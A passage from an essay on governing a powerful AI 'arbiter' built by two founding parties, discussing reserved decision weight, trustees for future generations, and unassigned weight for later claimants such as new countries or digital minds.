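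The members could enforce the reserve through the treaty, but an outsider could enforce it mainly by resuming training of advanced models. The outsider would then lose its good standing, and countries that couldn't train such models would not have this leverage at all.

### Trustees

A reserved weight still requires someone to say what C wants. Baum notes that for people who don't exist yet, a proxy may be the only way to do this, and that the founders would have to decide whom to appoint and how to consult them. If C is a living population, it can choose its own proxy and replace one that A has bribed. People not yet born can't do either, so A and B might appoint a proxy who will reliably report that future people agree with them.

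A trustee also needs protection from the people it restrains. Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001 but didn't replace the first commissioner, whose term ended in 2006. Hungary set up a separate parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2008 and merged the office into the general ombudsman's a few years later. An arbiter could enforce a trustee's rights by rejecting any amendment the trustee hadn't approved. A court or a group of outside countries might appoint the trustee, but only if A and B accepted this when they built the arbiter.

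### Weight held back for later claimants

The founders could leave some weight unassigned until new claimants appear, such as countries that don't exist yet or digital minds. But unassigned weight doesn't affect the arbiter's choices until someone claims it. If A and B have 45% each and the other 10% is unassigned, the arbiter makes the same choices as if they had half each, and it picks Z over V. By the time C's successors could claim their 10%, the pollution might be irreversible.

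To avoid this, the founders could have a trustee use the weight until someone claims it, or they could set aside resources as well as weight. The arbiter could keep 10 of every 100 units in reserve and guard them against A and B. It would need a rule for recognising claimants and a cap on the total they could receive, or A could create a million digital minds to claim the reserve on its behalf. With a cap, claimants would reduce each other's shares but not A's or B's, which makes the promise easier for the founders to keep.

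An arbiter could enforce any of these protections, but someone has to get A and B to include them. Countries that make essential chip equipment might refuse to sell it unless the founders reserved weight for outsiders, though a country with that much leverage could probably get its own seat and ignore the other outsiders. People not yet born can't ask for protection, so they would have to rely on others. Voters in A or B could insist on a trustee for their grandchildren, and the engineers could refuse to build an arbiter without one.
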